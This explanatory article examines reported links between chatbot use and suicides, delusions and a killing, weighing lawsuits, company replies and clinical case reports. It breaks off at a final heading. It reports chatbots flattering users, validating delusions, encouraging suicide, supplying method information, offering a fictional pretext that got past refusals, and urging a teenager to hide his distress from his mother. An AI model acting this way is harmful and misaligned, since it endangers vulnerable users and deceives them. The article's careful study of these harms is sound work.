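# Chatbot-linked harms to mental health and their place among AI risks

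## What counts as a chatbot-linked harm, and what is disputed about it?

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Today's best-known chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Since 2023, families, journalists, clinicians and lawyers have linked chatbot conversations to suicides, delusions and some killings. A chatbot-linked harm is an injury in which someone reports chatbot use as a factor, whether or not it was a cause. The definition is broad because in most of these cases nobody has established what the chatbot contributed.

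Anyone who is thinking about suicide, or who is worried about someone else, should contact a local emergency number or a crisis helpline.

It is no longer unusual for people in distress to turn to a chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) cites a national US survey from November 2025 in which about 19% of people aged 12 to 21 had at some time asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Nearly two-thirds of those users had told nobody about it. More than nine in ten rated the advice as helpful, though the survey's investigators cautioned that a flattering tone might partly explain those ratings. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) notes that some users also describe feeling happier or having fewer suicidal thoughts, so taking chatbots away would have drawbacks.

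Reports of harm differ greatly in their strength as evidence. A lawsuit contains allegations that a court may never rule on, and a company's reply comes from a party with an interest in the outcome. A clinical observation records what a doctor saw in a patient, usually without a comparison group, while a measured result comes from a study that counted or compared cases under stated rules. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, separate company data, lawsuits and press reports from research, and warn that single cases and untested allegations do not represent users in general or show what caused the harm. Of the 119 articles they gathered, 32 were general discussions with no original data. Only seven dealt mainly with delusions or psychosis, compared with 36 on emotional dependence.

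### How a chatbot produces a reply

The company that builds a chatbot first trains a model on a very large body of text to estimate which token (a word or a piece of a word) is likely to come next. To answer a user, the program gives the model the conversation so far, usually with the company's own instructions at the top. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

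Many chatbots can now search the web, but nothing in this basic loop checks a reply against the facts. The output can therefore look coherent, caring or authoritative without being grounded in verified facts, as Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*. Engineers call made-up information presented as fact a "hallucination". The term can be confusing in this field because psychiatrists use it for seeing or hearing things that are not there.

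A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, including any fears and theories the user has expressed. After weeks of conversation, it can therefore give replies that it would not have given on the first day.

After the first stage of training, a model can continue a text but converses poorly, so companies train it further. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score samples of the model's replies for quality and safety, and training then makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. This reduces harmful content, but it also makes the model's replies reflect the raters' preferences. Dohnány and colleagues argue that raters tend to reward agreement because people like to hear their own views confirmed. The result can be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Companies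 use the score as a proxy for how well a reply serves the user, but a reply can score highly without serving the user at all.

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are general-purpose products that people use for tasks such as writing, programming and looking things up. Companies design or market companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, as friends, partners or characters. Both kinds can run on similar models. They differ mostly in the personality the company gives them and the uses it promotes.

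In practice, users ignore the boundary. Many people confide in assistants, and Diel and colleagues report that much of the severe harm in the literature arose when people used general-purpose chatbots on their own, with no clinician involved. The boundary matters more in law because, as Dohnány and colleagues explain, the rules for medical software do not cover assistants that companies don't market as medical products, even when many people use them for support.

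### Why clinicians object to the label "AI psychosis"

A delusion is a fixed false belief that a person holds despite clear evidence against it and that their culture does not explain. Psychosis is a broader condition in which a person loses contact with reality, with symptoms such as delusions, hallucinations and disorganised speech. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan. Delusions and suicidal ideation can each occur without the other, although some of the reported cases involve both.

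In August 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in an editorial in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might bring on delusions. He had no verified cases, and later said in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* that he had relied on a "gut feeling" from trying the programs himself. As Dolan (2025) summarises his argument in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, the user seems to be talking to someone alive but knows that it is a machine, and this conflict might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis, especially if the chatbot confirmed far-fetched ideas. Østergaard illustrated the risk with imagined patients, such as one who believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying through the chatbot and another who believed that he and ChatGPT had devised a plan to save the planet.

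Østergaard returned to the subject in August 2025, after users, relatives and journalists had written to him with accounts that resembled the examples he had invented. He treated these accounts as anecdotes. He told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain" of a causal link, but that his opinion was of little interest until researchers had tested the hypothesis. He asked for case reports by clinicians who had examined the patients, interviews with the patients, and experiments with volunteers.

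By then the press called such cases "AI psychosis". The term covers delusions that begin or worsen during chatbot use, and it is not a diagnosis. Many clinicians dislike it. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco, objects that it presupposes a cause. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, he describes a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania and do not cause it. Heavy chatbot use might be a similar sign, and Sarma prefers "AI-associated psychosis", which leaves open whether the chatbot caused the psychosis.

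The word "psychosis" in "AI psychosis" is also disputed. Most accounts describe delusions, and Olisaeloka and colleagues find far fewer reports of hallucinations or disordered thinking. James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, told *Wired* that "AI delusional disorder" would be a better term, according to *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, a post on a linguistics mailing list.

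John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School who specialises in psychosis, expected from news reports to see a wave of patients with "AI psychosis" in his clinic, but did not. In Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), he says the press applies the label whenever AI is involved at all, which makes it harder to recognise the people whose illness a chatbot may really have triggered. His is one clinician's observation, though. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients with delusions about AI and searched their hospital's records as a result, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

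There is also a dispute about whether the phenomenon is new. Patients have long believed that the radio or the television was sending them messages, and the commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* treats chatbots as a continuation of this pattern. The comparison holds for someone who merely has beliefs about a chatbot, but it fits less well once the person starts talking to it because, as Torous points out, a chatbot answers and a television cannot. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, propose that the chatbot's personalised replies may help to build the delusion. Their term, "AI-associated delusions", is probably the most accurate of those in use, since it doesn't imply that AI is the cause or that the person has a full psychosis.

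### Four relations between a chatbot and a harm

Torous would like clinicians to stop asking whether a case is "AI psychosis" and instead ask what part the chatbot played. That question is just as useful in cases of suicide. A chatbot can be related to a harm in at least four ways, and an invented case illustrates each.

A chatbot may have been present in a case without contributing to the harm. For example, a man who has believed for years that his neighbours listen to him through the walls might use a chatbot to translate recipes, then tell doctors when he enters hospital that the chatbot is part of the plot. Without it, he would have had the same illness and suspected some other device. In the Vanderbilt records, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* identifies 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, the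 same number as the raters judged to have AI psychosis.

A chatbot may have failed to help. For example, a student tells a chatbot late one night that she no longer wants to be alive. It offers sympathy about her exams and goes back to her essay, without giving a crisis message or suggesting that she talk to anyone. Her despair is no deeper than before, but the chatbot has missed a chance to interrupt it. Calling this a harm requires comparing the chatbot with one that had a working safeguard (a feature meant to prevent harm, such as a refusal, a crisis message, an age check or human review). Compared with having no chatbot, she may have lost nothing, since she might have told no one.

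A chatbot may have made an existing problem worse. For example, a woman who has kept her paranoia under control with treatment might ask a chatbot whether her colleagues' silence in meetings means something. Over several weeks, she finds more and more grounds for suspicion in its replies, until she stops going to work. She might have relapsed anyway, but later or less severely. A chatbot can also make a problem worse without giving any single bad answer. Sarma told UCSF Magazine about a colleague's patient, anxious about her health, who asks ChatGPT the same question about an ache twenty times a day. Each reply is sensible and reassuring, but no person is there to notice the repetition, which Sarma thinks could be feeding her anxiety.

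A chatbot may also have started the problem. For example, a surveyor with no personal or family history of mental illness might ask a chatbot about old maps and, after a month of ever longer conversations, become certain that he has found a code governments are hiding. His conviction fades once he stops the conversations. Starting the problem is the most serious role a chatbot can have, and the hardest to prove. A clean medical history does not rule out a hidden vulnerability, and people in such episodes have often gone without sleep and withdrawn from their friends, either of which can help push a vulnerable person into psychosis. Kahlon and colleagues cite a review that found it still unclear whether chatbots can produce psychosis in people with no prior vulnerability.

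These judgements all depend on what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot, which nobody can observe in a single case. A transcript is strong evidence of what the chatbot wrote and when, but much weaker evidence about the person's illness. The chatbot's role can also change during a conversation. If the student's chatbot later agreed with her that her situation was hopeless, it would have gone from failing to help to making things worse. In other cases, a developing illness drives someone to the chatbot, which then aggravates the illness.

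Torous and two co-authors have published a similar scheme for psychosis. They call the chatbot a catalyst if it triggers symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness, an amplifier if it worsens existing symptoms, a co-author if it encourages the user towards risky acts through a story that develops over time, and an object if the delusion is about the chatbot. Psychiatric News reports that the Vanderbilt raters, applying these categories, chose amplifier most often and catalyst rarely. The scheme has no category for a chatbot that failed to help. That omission matters a good deal for suicide, where the whole complaint can be that the chatbot missed a warning, but little for delusions.

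### The competing claims

Even people who agree about a particular case may disagree about how much such cases matter beside the other risks of AI. Public debate contains four main positions:

- Injury to individuals is the urgent problem, because people are being hurt now and better safeguards could protect some of them.
- Companies' power over users is the larger problem, that is, a company's ability to shape what its users see, believe and do, and to hold their data, without answering to them.
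- Both matter less than catastrophic misuse of AI or loss of control, the risk that advanced AI acts against human intentions and that nobody can correct it.
- The injuries are rare and overstated, because news reports select striking cases and often leave out the medical history.

Clinicians mostly argue about the first and last of these claims. Østergaard considers stricter safety requirements for chatbot companies as urgent as research, while Torous thinks it is "very rare" for a chatbot to be the catalyst. Both could be right, since a rare injury can still be grave and preventable. The claim about power gets little attention in the medical literature. Diel and colleagues list structural risks such as data mining, misuse for marketing and the sudden shutdown of a service on which users depend, but nothing close to a company deliberately changing what its users believe.

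Better counting could do much to settle whether the injuries are rare. But how they rank among AI risks also depends on how much weight a person gives to a death that has already happened compared with a less certain harm that might reach hundreds of millions of users, or everyone.

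## What happened in the suicide cases?

The public knows about these deaths mainly through bereaved families, their lawyers and the reporters they spoke to. The six cases below span 2023 to 2026. Four led to lawsuits, so much of what follows is allegation. The public chat logs are selected excerpts.

### The first two cases: Chai and Character.AI

In March 2023 a Belgian man in his thirties killed himself after talking for six weeks with "Eliza", a character on the companion app Chai. He was already extremely anxious about climate change and, by his widow's account, found an outlet in the chatbot. Chat logs she shared with the press reportedly show the chatbot encouraging his idea that he could give up his life in exchange for AI saving the planet. It also reportedly asked why, if he wanted to die, he had not done so sooner, and told him that the two of them would live together in paradise.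 Chai's founder acknowledged the death and said the company was improving the model's safety, including by adding a supportive text beneath conversations on unsafe topics.

The man's idea of a bargain with AI looks like a delusion, so his case belongs partly with the cases involving delusions. A few printed lines aren't enough to show whether he had the idea before he talked to the chatbot or formed it while talking to it.

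Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024. He had used Character.AI for about ten months, mostly to talk to a character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother alleges in her lawsuit that he became intensely attached to the character and withdrew from other people. Doctors had diagnosed mild Asperger's syndrome when he was a child, and he saw a therapist a few times for anxiety and mood problems in the months before his death.

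According to the lawsuit, Setzer had expressed suicidal thoughts to the chatbot, and in their last conversation it asked him to "come home to me as soon as possible, my love". The message does not mention death and would be ordinary in romantic role-play, which is what the product was for, but a boy who had been writing about suicide could have read it as an invitation. In an earlier exchange that reporters published, the same character had told him not to talk of hurting himself. Character.AI responded by describing its moderation of inappropriate content and its reminders that the characters are fictional, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’*. The company's reply did not address what the chatbot had written to Setzer. A judge later allowed the lawsuit to proceed.

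### Sophie Rottenberg: good advice and nobody to alert

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died in February 2025. For months she had talked about her mental health with ChatGPT, which played the part of a therapist called Harry. Her parents found the conversations five months after her death. Her mother has written that Rottenberg had been ill only briefly, with a mixture of mood and hormonal symptoms, and that she hid her suicidal thoughts from the human therapist she was also seeing.

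The chatbot urged her to seek more help. Her case differs from the others because the main complaint is about what the chatbot could not do. A therapist who learns that a patient has a suicide plan can call a relative or an ambulance, while ChatGPT could only write another message. In The New York Times' *A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In* (2025), Shelby Rowe, who directs the Suicide Prevention Resource Center at the University of Oklahoma, said that people who turn to a chatbot will get empathy but not help.

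This was partly company policy. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, and was exploring a way for teenagers to name an emergency contact, the Los Angeles Times reported. Such a contact might not have helped Rottenberg, who was an adult and hid her condition from the people around her. She might also have told the program less if she had known that it might alert someone.

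Without the chatbot, she might have told her therapist the truth, or told nobody. Her mother believes the chatbot made it easier for her to hide how ill she was.

### Adam Raine: the family's account

Adam Raine's case has the fullest public record of the six. He was 16 and lived in California. He began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, opened a paid account in January 2025 and died on 11 April 2025.

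The New York Times reported that he had lost his place on the school basketball team and that a bowel condition had led him to finish the school year online. He became more isolated and often stayed up late. His family also remembered that he went to the gym with his brother almost every night and that his grades were improving.

In the *First Amended Complaint*, his parents' lawyers at Edelson PC allege that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April, and that by March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT. The first conversations about his feelings were fairly ordinary. When he wrote in late 2024 that he felt numb and saw no meaning in life, the chatbot responded with sympathy and encouraged him to think about what did feel meaningful. The lawyers object that it did not suggest seeing a mental health professional.

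In January he asked ChatGPT about suicide methods, and it gave him information. It sometimes added a crisis message or resisted at first, but he found that it would continue if he said he was writing a story. According to the lawyers, ChatGPT had suggested this workaround itself by offering to help if he was asking from "a writing or world-building angle".

The lawyers count four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April, and he described all of them to the chatbot. After the third and fourth, it recommended medical attention, but the conversation continued both times.

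The exchanges about his family are perhaps the most troubling in the complaint. After the second attempt, he asked whether people would notice an injury, and ChatGPT told him how to cover it. He then tried to get his mother to notice it without saying anything, but she did not react. ChatGPT replied that this must feel like confirmation of his worst fears and added, "You're not invisible to me." Three days later, after he had a hard conversation with his mother, ChatGPT told him it was "honestly wise" not to open up to her about this kind of pain for now. He also wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and proposed making their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you".

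Shortly before he died, Raine told ChatGPT that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT answered that this did not mean he owed them survival, and it offered to help him write them a letter. On his last night, the chatbot answered technical questions about his preparations. His mother found him a few hours later.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered the lawsuit in a court filing on 25 November 2025. The company called the death devastating but said a full reading of the chats showed that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Its lawyers said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. They also said he had told it about risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that went back several years before he first used ChatGPT.

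OpenAI also described other influences on Raine in its filing, Metz reports in *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen’s death*. The company said he had told the chatbot that he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they ignored him. It said he had found detailed information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform, and had described a new medication as making his suicidal thoughts worse. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its rules, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm and bypassing its safety measures. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and told Metz that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using the chatbot in the way it was programmed to work.

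Both sides' evidence indicates that Raine's suicidal thoughts began before he used ChatGPT. The family's complaint quotes him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11, so ChatGPT is unlikely to have started the problem. But the family mainly claims that ChatGPT made an existing problem worse and failed to interrupt it, and his history doesn't refute either claim. That history arguably makes the chatbot's replies more serious, since he had told ChatGPT about it.

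The argument about rules concerns legal blame more than cause. If the complaint quotes the chats fairly, the chatbot itself suggested the fictional pretext, which also weakens the argument.

The referrals are harder to assess because accounts differ. In testimony to Congress, Raine's father disputed that ChatGPT had directed his son to the US crisis line, according to WBHM's *Their teenage sons died by suicide. Now, they are sounding an alarm*. But The New York Times had reported that he saw messages encouraging his son to contact a helpline "again and again" in the chats, and the family's lawyers acknowledge that ChatGPT sometimes gave crisis resources. The lawyers also gave reporters the account data, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. From those data, The Washington Post's *74 suicide warnings* (2025) counted 74 warnings and 243 mentions of the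 method Raine used. The count of 74 does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's figure, because OpenAI also included suggestions that Raine talk to someone he trusted.

It is therefore fairly clear that ChatGPT told Raine to get help many times. The dispute is over how much weight those messages deserve when others in the same conversations told him to keep his pain from his mother. Counting the referrals treats them all alike, even if ChatGPT gave him the information he wanted right after one.

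The family's most quoted figure has a similar weakness. Edelson PC counts 1,275 mentions of suicide by the chatbot and 213 by Raine, a ratio of six to one. These counts show that the subject filled the conversations, but not who introduced it or kept raising it, because chatbots usually write much more than their users do. They also don't show how many of the mentions were harmful, since a message urging someone to call a suicide helpline would add to the total.

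OpenAI has conceded part of the family's case. It told The New York Times that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, where parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". The newspaper also quoted a message to staff in which Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, wrote that the safeguards "did not work as intended" in some of the replies Raine received in his last days. OpenAI still denies that its product caused his death.

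### Zane Shamblin and Mathias Habib

Zane Shamblin was 23 and had recently completed a master's degree at Texas A&M University when he died in July 2025. Court documents cited by PolitiFact indicate that he had used ChatGPT for at least fifteen months, at first for homework. His family's lawsuit quotes messages from his last hours. In one, ChatGPT told him, "you're not rushing, you're just ready". In another, it praised him and said goodbye. The family also alleges that in the preceding weeks the chatbot supported his decision not to contact his mother on her birthday.

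If the quotations are accurate, they are among the clearest examples of encouragement in any of the six cases. Their effect on Shamblin is harder to judge, because no public account describes his earlier health in as much detail as both sides have given about Raine's.

Shamblin's family was one of several that sued OpenAI in November 2025. Later that month, the company had still not responded directly to these cases, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. OpenAI has since said that it will approach all such cases with care and begin with the facts, and it repeated this general position when a California court grouped the lawsuits together.

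Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, died on 22 April 2026. In October his parents sued OpenAI with the help of Tech Justice Law, an organisation that brings cases against technology companies. Their lawyers describe him as healthy, with no history of mental illness, and say that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. They allege that ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. His father described "a few conversations" over three months, while one of the lawyers described months of conversations. He apparently used ChatGPT much less than Raine did.

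If the allegation is right, Habib's case is the closest of the six to one in which a chatbot started the problem. That depends on whether the chatbot raised these subjects "unprompted", which the full transcript should show. The lawyers' announcement doesn't quote the chats or include a reply from OpenAI.

The claim that Habib had no earlier difficulties also needs caution, because teenagers often hide suicidal thoughts from their families. Raine's mother is a therapist, yet his parents told The New York Times that they had not realised how much he was suffering until they read his conversations. The lack of a reported history is evidence that Habib was well, but not strong evidence.

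### Four kinds of alleged conduct

The allegations in these cases are that the chatbot encouraged suicide, gave information about it, isolated the user from other people, or failed to interrupt a crisis. These four allegations need separate treatment because the evidence for them differs and a company would have to do different things to prevent each behavior.

Published extracts support the claim that the chatbot encouraged suicide in the Belgian, Raine and Shamblin cases. Setzer's last exchange is ambiguous, and in Habib's case the claim rests on his lawyers' account. Rottenberg's chatbot urged her to get help. In most of the published exchanges, the user expresses despair or announces a decision, and the chatbot treats it as understandable, brave or settled rather than telling the person to die. Such replies are much harder to filter out than direct instructions, because sympathy for someone's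 pain is often the right response, and the harm depends on what the chatbot is expressing sympathy for.

The evidence that a chatbot gave dangerous information is strongest for Raine, whose lawyers reproduce questions and answers at length. Some evidence independent of the lawsuits comes from Annika Schoene, an AI safety researcher at Northeastern University, who tested whether five chatbots would give advice on suicide and self-harm. She told The New York Times that only Pi, made by Inflection AI, and the free version of ChatGPT refused throughout. The paid version of ChatGPT gave dangerous information. The test was small, but it shows that an outsider could get such answers from the kind of account Raine had. OpenAI's point that he also found information elsewhere is relevant to whether the answers made a difference. Schoene accepts that the internet is full of such material, but thinks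 chatbots differ in how quickly they answer and how closely they tailor the answer to the person.

The chat logs cannot by themselves establish whether the chatbot isolated Raine from his family. The quoted messages about his mother show it discouraging him from confiding in her, at least on those occasions, but The New York Times found that it also repeatedly recommended that he tell someone how he felt. Online schooling had already left him more alone. Setzer's mother also links her son's withdrawal to the chatbot in her lawsuit, but a boy who was becoming depressed might have withdrawn anyway.

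**Failure to interrupt** is the best supported of the four as a description of what happened. Raine reported several suicide attempts and the conversations continued, and OpenAI admits that its safeguards weaken in long exchanges. Edelson PC also cites OpenAI's test results for GPT-4o, the model Raine used. It handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly every time in single-message tests, but only 73.5% of the time in longer dialogues.

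People disagree more about what the chatbot should have done instead. The Raines want ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of suicide or self-harm. An earlier version came close to this, giving a crisis line and otherwise not engaging. A member of OpenAI's safety team told The New York Times that the company dropped this approach because experts advised that continued dialogue might offer better support, and because users who treated the chatbot as a diary found the sudden refusals jarring. Edelson PC alleges instead that OpenAI removed the refusal in May 2024, just before launching GPT-4o, to keep people talking for longer.

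Both explanations could be partly true. The chats record what ChatGPT wrote, so they cannot show why OpenAI designed it that way or whether the company set out to make users dependent, as the complaints more broadly allege. These claims about intent are so far only allegations, and proving them would require internal documents or testimony.

Rottenberg's case fits only loosely into this last group, because her chatbot did give the advice that a safeguard is supposed to produce.

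### How selection shapes the cases

A death is linked to a chatbot only if someone finds the conversations. Raine's father found them while looking through his son's phone for text messages and social media, and Rottenberg's parents took five months to find hers. Other families may never look, or may be unable to open the account. There could therefore be more cases than are known, even if the chatbot's role in some known cases is overstated.

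Lawyers then choose which cases to bring. They have good reason to prefer a case with a young victim, a well-preserved record and shocking messages over a quieter one like Rottenberg's. The same few organisations also appear repeatedly. Tech Justice Law helped to bring the first lawsuits against Character.AI, and its lawyers have also worked on the Raine, Shamblin and Habib cases. The complaints describe the products in similar terms, as designed to manipulate users and make them dependent, but because the same lawyers worked on several of them, the similarity is not independent confirmation.

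The public accounts of the chats within each case are also selective. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the Raines' original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats that needed more context, but it does not say that any quotation is false. OpenAI's own public filing summarises the chats selectively to support its defence. Someone who read only that summary would learn about the 100 referrals but not about the advice to keep quiet at home, while the complaint gives the reverse impression. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and said in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

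News coverage can make this evidence look broader than it is, because dozens of outlets may repeat the same few lines from one set of extracts. The Raines declined to give The New York Times the full transcript, so the exchanges the newspaper printed came from the complaint.

The cases also leave out people whom a chatbot helped, since nobody sues over a suicide that did not happen. The New York Times mentions a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, some of whom said they no longer had suicidal thoughts. These self-reports are as hard to check as the families' belief that their relatives would be alive without the chatbots.

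ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by the summer of 2025. In a group that large, some people would die by suicide after using it even if it had no effect on them, so the number of known cases is almost no help in estimating how many deaths ChatGPT causes.

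## What happened in the cases of delusional thinking?

The suicide cases became public mostly through families and their lawyers. For the delusion cases, doctors who examined the patients have also published a small number of medical reports. In the two most detailed reports, the doctors had also read the chatbot's messages to the patients.

### A man with drug-induced mania

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department. About a week earlier, he had taken psilocybin (the active drug in magic mushrooms), ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event, and had then slept about five hours in six nights. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that someone should study it. He had also been talking intensively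 to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to make sense of his drug experience. His doctors diagnosed drug-induced mania (a state of abnormally high mood and energy) with psychotic features.

The patient gave his doctors a transcript in which ChatGPT told him to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But most of its replies supported his grandiose ideas. It wrote that his brain was not fried but "finally unboxed", and it gave him branding advice for publicising his revelations. When he asked what mania was, it replied that manic people usually lose insight, and treated his "checking in" as a sign of strength. He later wrote that he had begun to ignore his family, friends and doctors, so this reassurance came from one of the few sources he still trusted.

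In the emergency department he refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, and said the chatbot's advice had influenced him. The doctors judged that he could not make a sound decision about admission and detained him under mental health law. He then agreed to take the drug.

Shah and Morrin think the mixture of drugs, not the chatbot, is the more likely primary cause of his illness. He had also hardly slept, and he was under strain from his work, gambling debts and the death of a parent a few years earlier. All of these are linked to mania and psychosis in people who have never used a chatbot. His recovery does not show which factors made him ill, because his care plan barred him from ChatGPT during the same weeks in which he stopped taking drugs, slept properly and received treatment.

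There is better evidence that the chatbot interfered with his treatment, since he gave its advice as a reason for refusing the medication and the transcript contains that advice. But the delay seems to have been short, and he later stopped olanzapine again and continued to recover without it. He also reports that another language model, given the same prompt, suggested he speak to a doctor. One patient's informal test is limited evidence, but it suggests that a chatbot could have answered him differently.

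### A woman looking for her dead brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional in California who had never had psychosis or mania. She had worked with language models and understood how they function. After what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call, she started using ChatGPT for various tasks. One was to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

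ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. During another sleepless night, she pressed it for more and told it to use "magical realism energy". It then listed traces of him online and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it told her she was not crazy and that a door was waiting for her to knock. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing she could communicate with her brother. The delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

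Because she had no earlier psychosis, this is one of the better-documented possible cases of a chatbot starting a delusion. But she had other risk factors: depression, anxiety, a prescribed stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, very little sleep and, by her own description, a tendency toward magical thinking. Pierre and colleagues conclude from the chat logs that ChatGPT clearly helped the delusions to form, rather than merely featuring in them as a television might. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in the case, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

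Three months later the psychosis returned. Her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had lost sleep while travelling. She was again having long conversations with ChatGPT, which now ran on GPT-5, but found it "much harder to manipulate". This time the delusions arose largely without its encouragement. The relapse is evidence that she could become psychotic without a chatbot agreeing with her, although the first episode may have made a second more likely.

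### Stein-Erik Soelberg

On 5 August 2025, police found the bodies of Suzanne Eberson Adams, 83, and her son Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. Medical examiners ruled her death a homicide and his a suicide. Soelberg had worked in the technology industry until 2021 and had lived with his mother since his divorce in 2018.

Much of what the public knows about Soelberg's chatbot use comes from the many conversations he posted on YouTube and Instagram. He called ChatGPT "Bobby" and considered it his best friend. According to press reports, he told it that his mother had tried to poison him through the air vents of his car, and it responded as if this were true. It claimed to find symbols connected with his mother and a demon on a receipt for Chinese food. It also told him that his risk of being deluded was "near zero".

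*KI-assoziierte Psychose* (Augustin, 2025) summarises *The Wall Street Journal*'s account of the case, in which ordinary use of ChatGPT became delusional within a few months. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, reviewed transcripts and recognised a typical course of psychosis, with feelings of persecution and religious delusions. His opinion is informed, but he based it on the transcripts and had not examined the man.

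In December 2025 the bank serving as executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI. The bank alleges that ChatGPT accepted every "seed" of Soelberg's delusional thinking and built it into a world of conspiracies that took over his life. The posted chats support the claim that ChatGPT agreed with him. They are much weaker evidence that it caused the killing, because ChatGPT doesn't tell him to hurt his mother in any of the messages described here, and Soelberg chose which conversations to publish. A newspaper headline saying that a chatbot had convinced a man to commit murder went well beyond what the chats show.

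Police reports of his alcohol problems and suicide threats go back to late 2018, about four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot is therefore more likely to have worsened an existing problem than to have started one. Still, the reports do not show that he had delusions before he used ChatGPT.

### Jonathan Gavalas

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025. His father sued Google in March 2026, in what appears to be the first lawsuit to blame Gemini for a death. The family's law firm, Edelson, also represents the parents of Adam Raine. Fine Day Radio reported that Gavalas had started using Gemini on 12 August for routine tasks such as shopping and had shown no signs of mental health problems at that point.

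The complaint alleges that Gemini convinced the man that it was a conscious superintelligence, that they were in love, and that he had been chosen to lead a war to free it, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*. It also allegedly told him that he was under federal investigation and that his father was a "foreign intelligence asset". O'Brien (2026) reports a further allegation that Gemini sent him on a failed mission near Miami International Airport to cause a "catastrophic accident" that would leave no records or witnesses.

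The family alleges that the chatbot then urged him to take his own life. When he said he was afraid of dying, it allegedly kept describing a digital "transference" through which he could join it, and helped him write a suicide note. Law Commentary's *Google Sued Over Gemini AI Chatbot’s Alleged Role in Man’s Suicide* also includes the claim that Google's systems recorded his conversations about violence and suicide but never triggered a human review.

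Google replied that Gemini had made clear to Gavalas that it was AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. The company also said it designs Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm. As in the Raine case, both sides' descriptions of the chats could be accurate. But if Gavalas held the beliefs the complaint describes, a reminder that Gemini was AI would hardly have helped, because his delusion was about a conscious AI.

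According to the complaint, the chatbot supplied much of the story. Soelberg, by contrast, brought his own suspicions to ChatGPT, which confirmed them. If the full transcript supports the complaint's account, it would be strong evidence that the chatbot did more than reflect an existing belief. But extracts selected by lawyers may not show who first proposed the story or whether it began as a game. The claim that the user had no earlier problems is weak, as it was in Mathias Habib's case, because families do not always know about such problems.

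### What 19 people's chat logs contain

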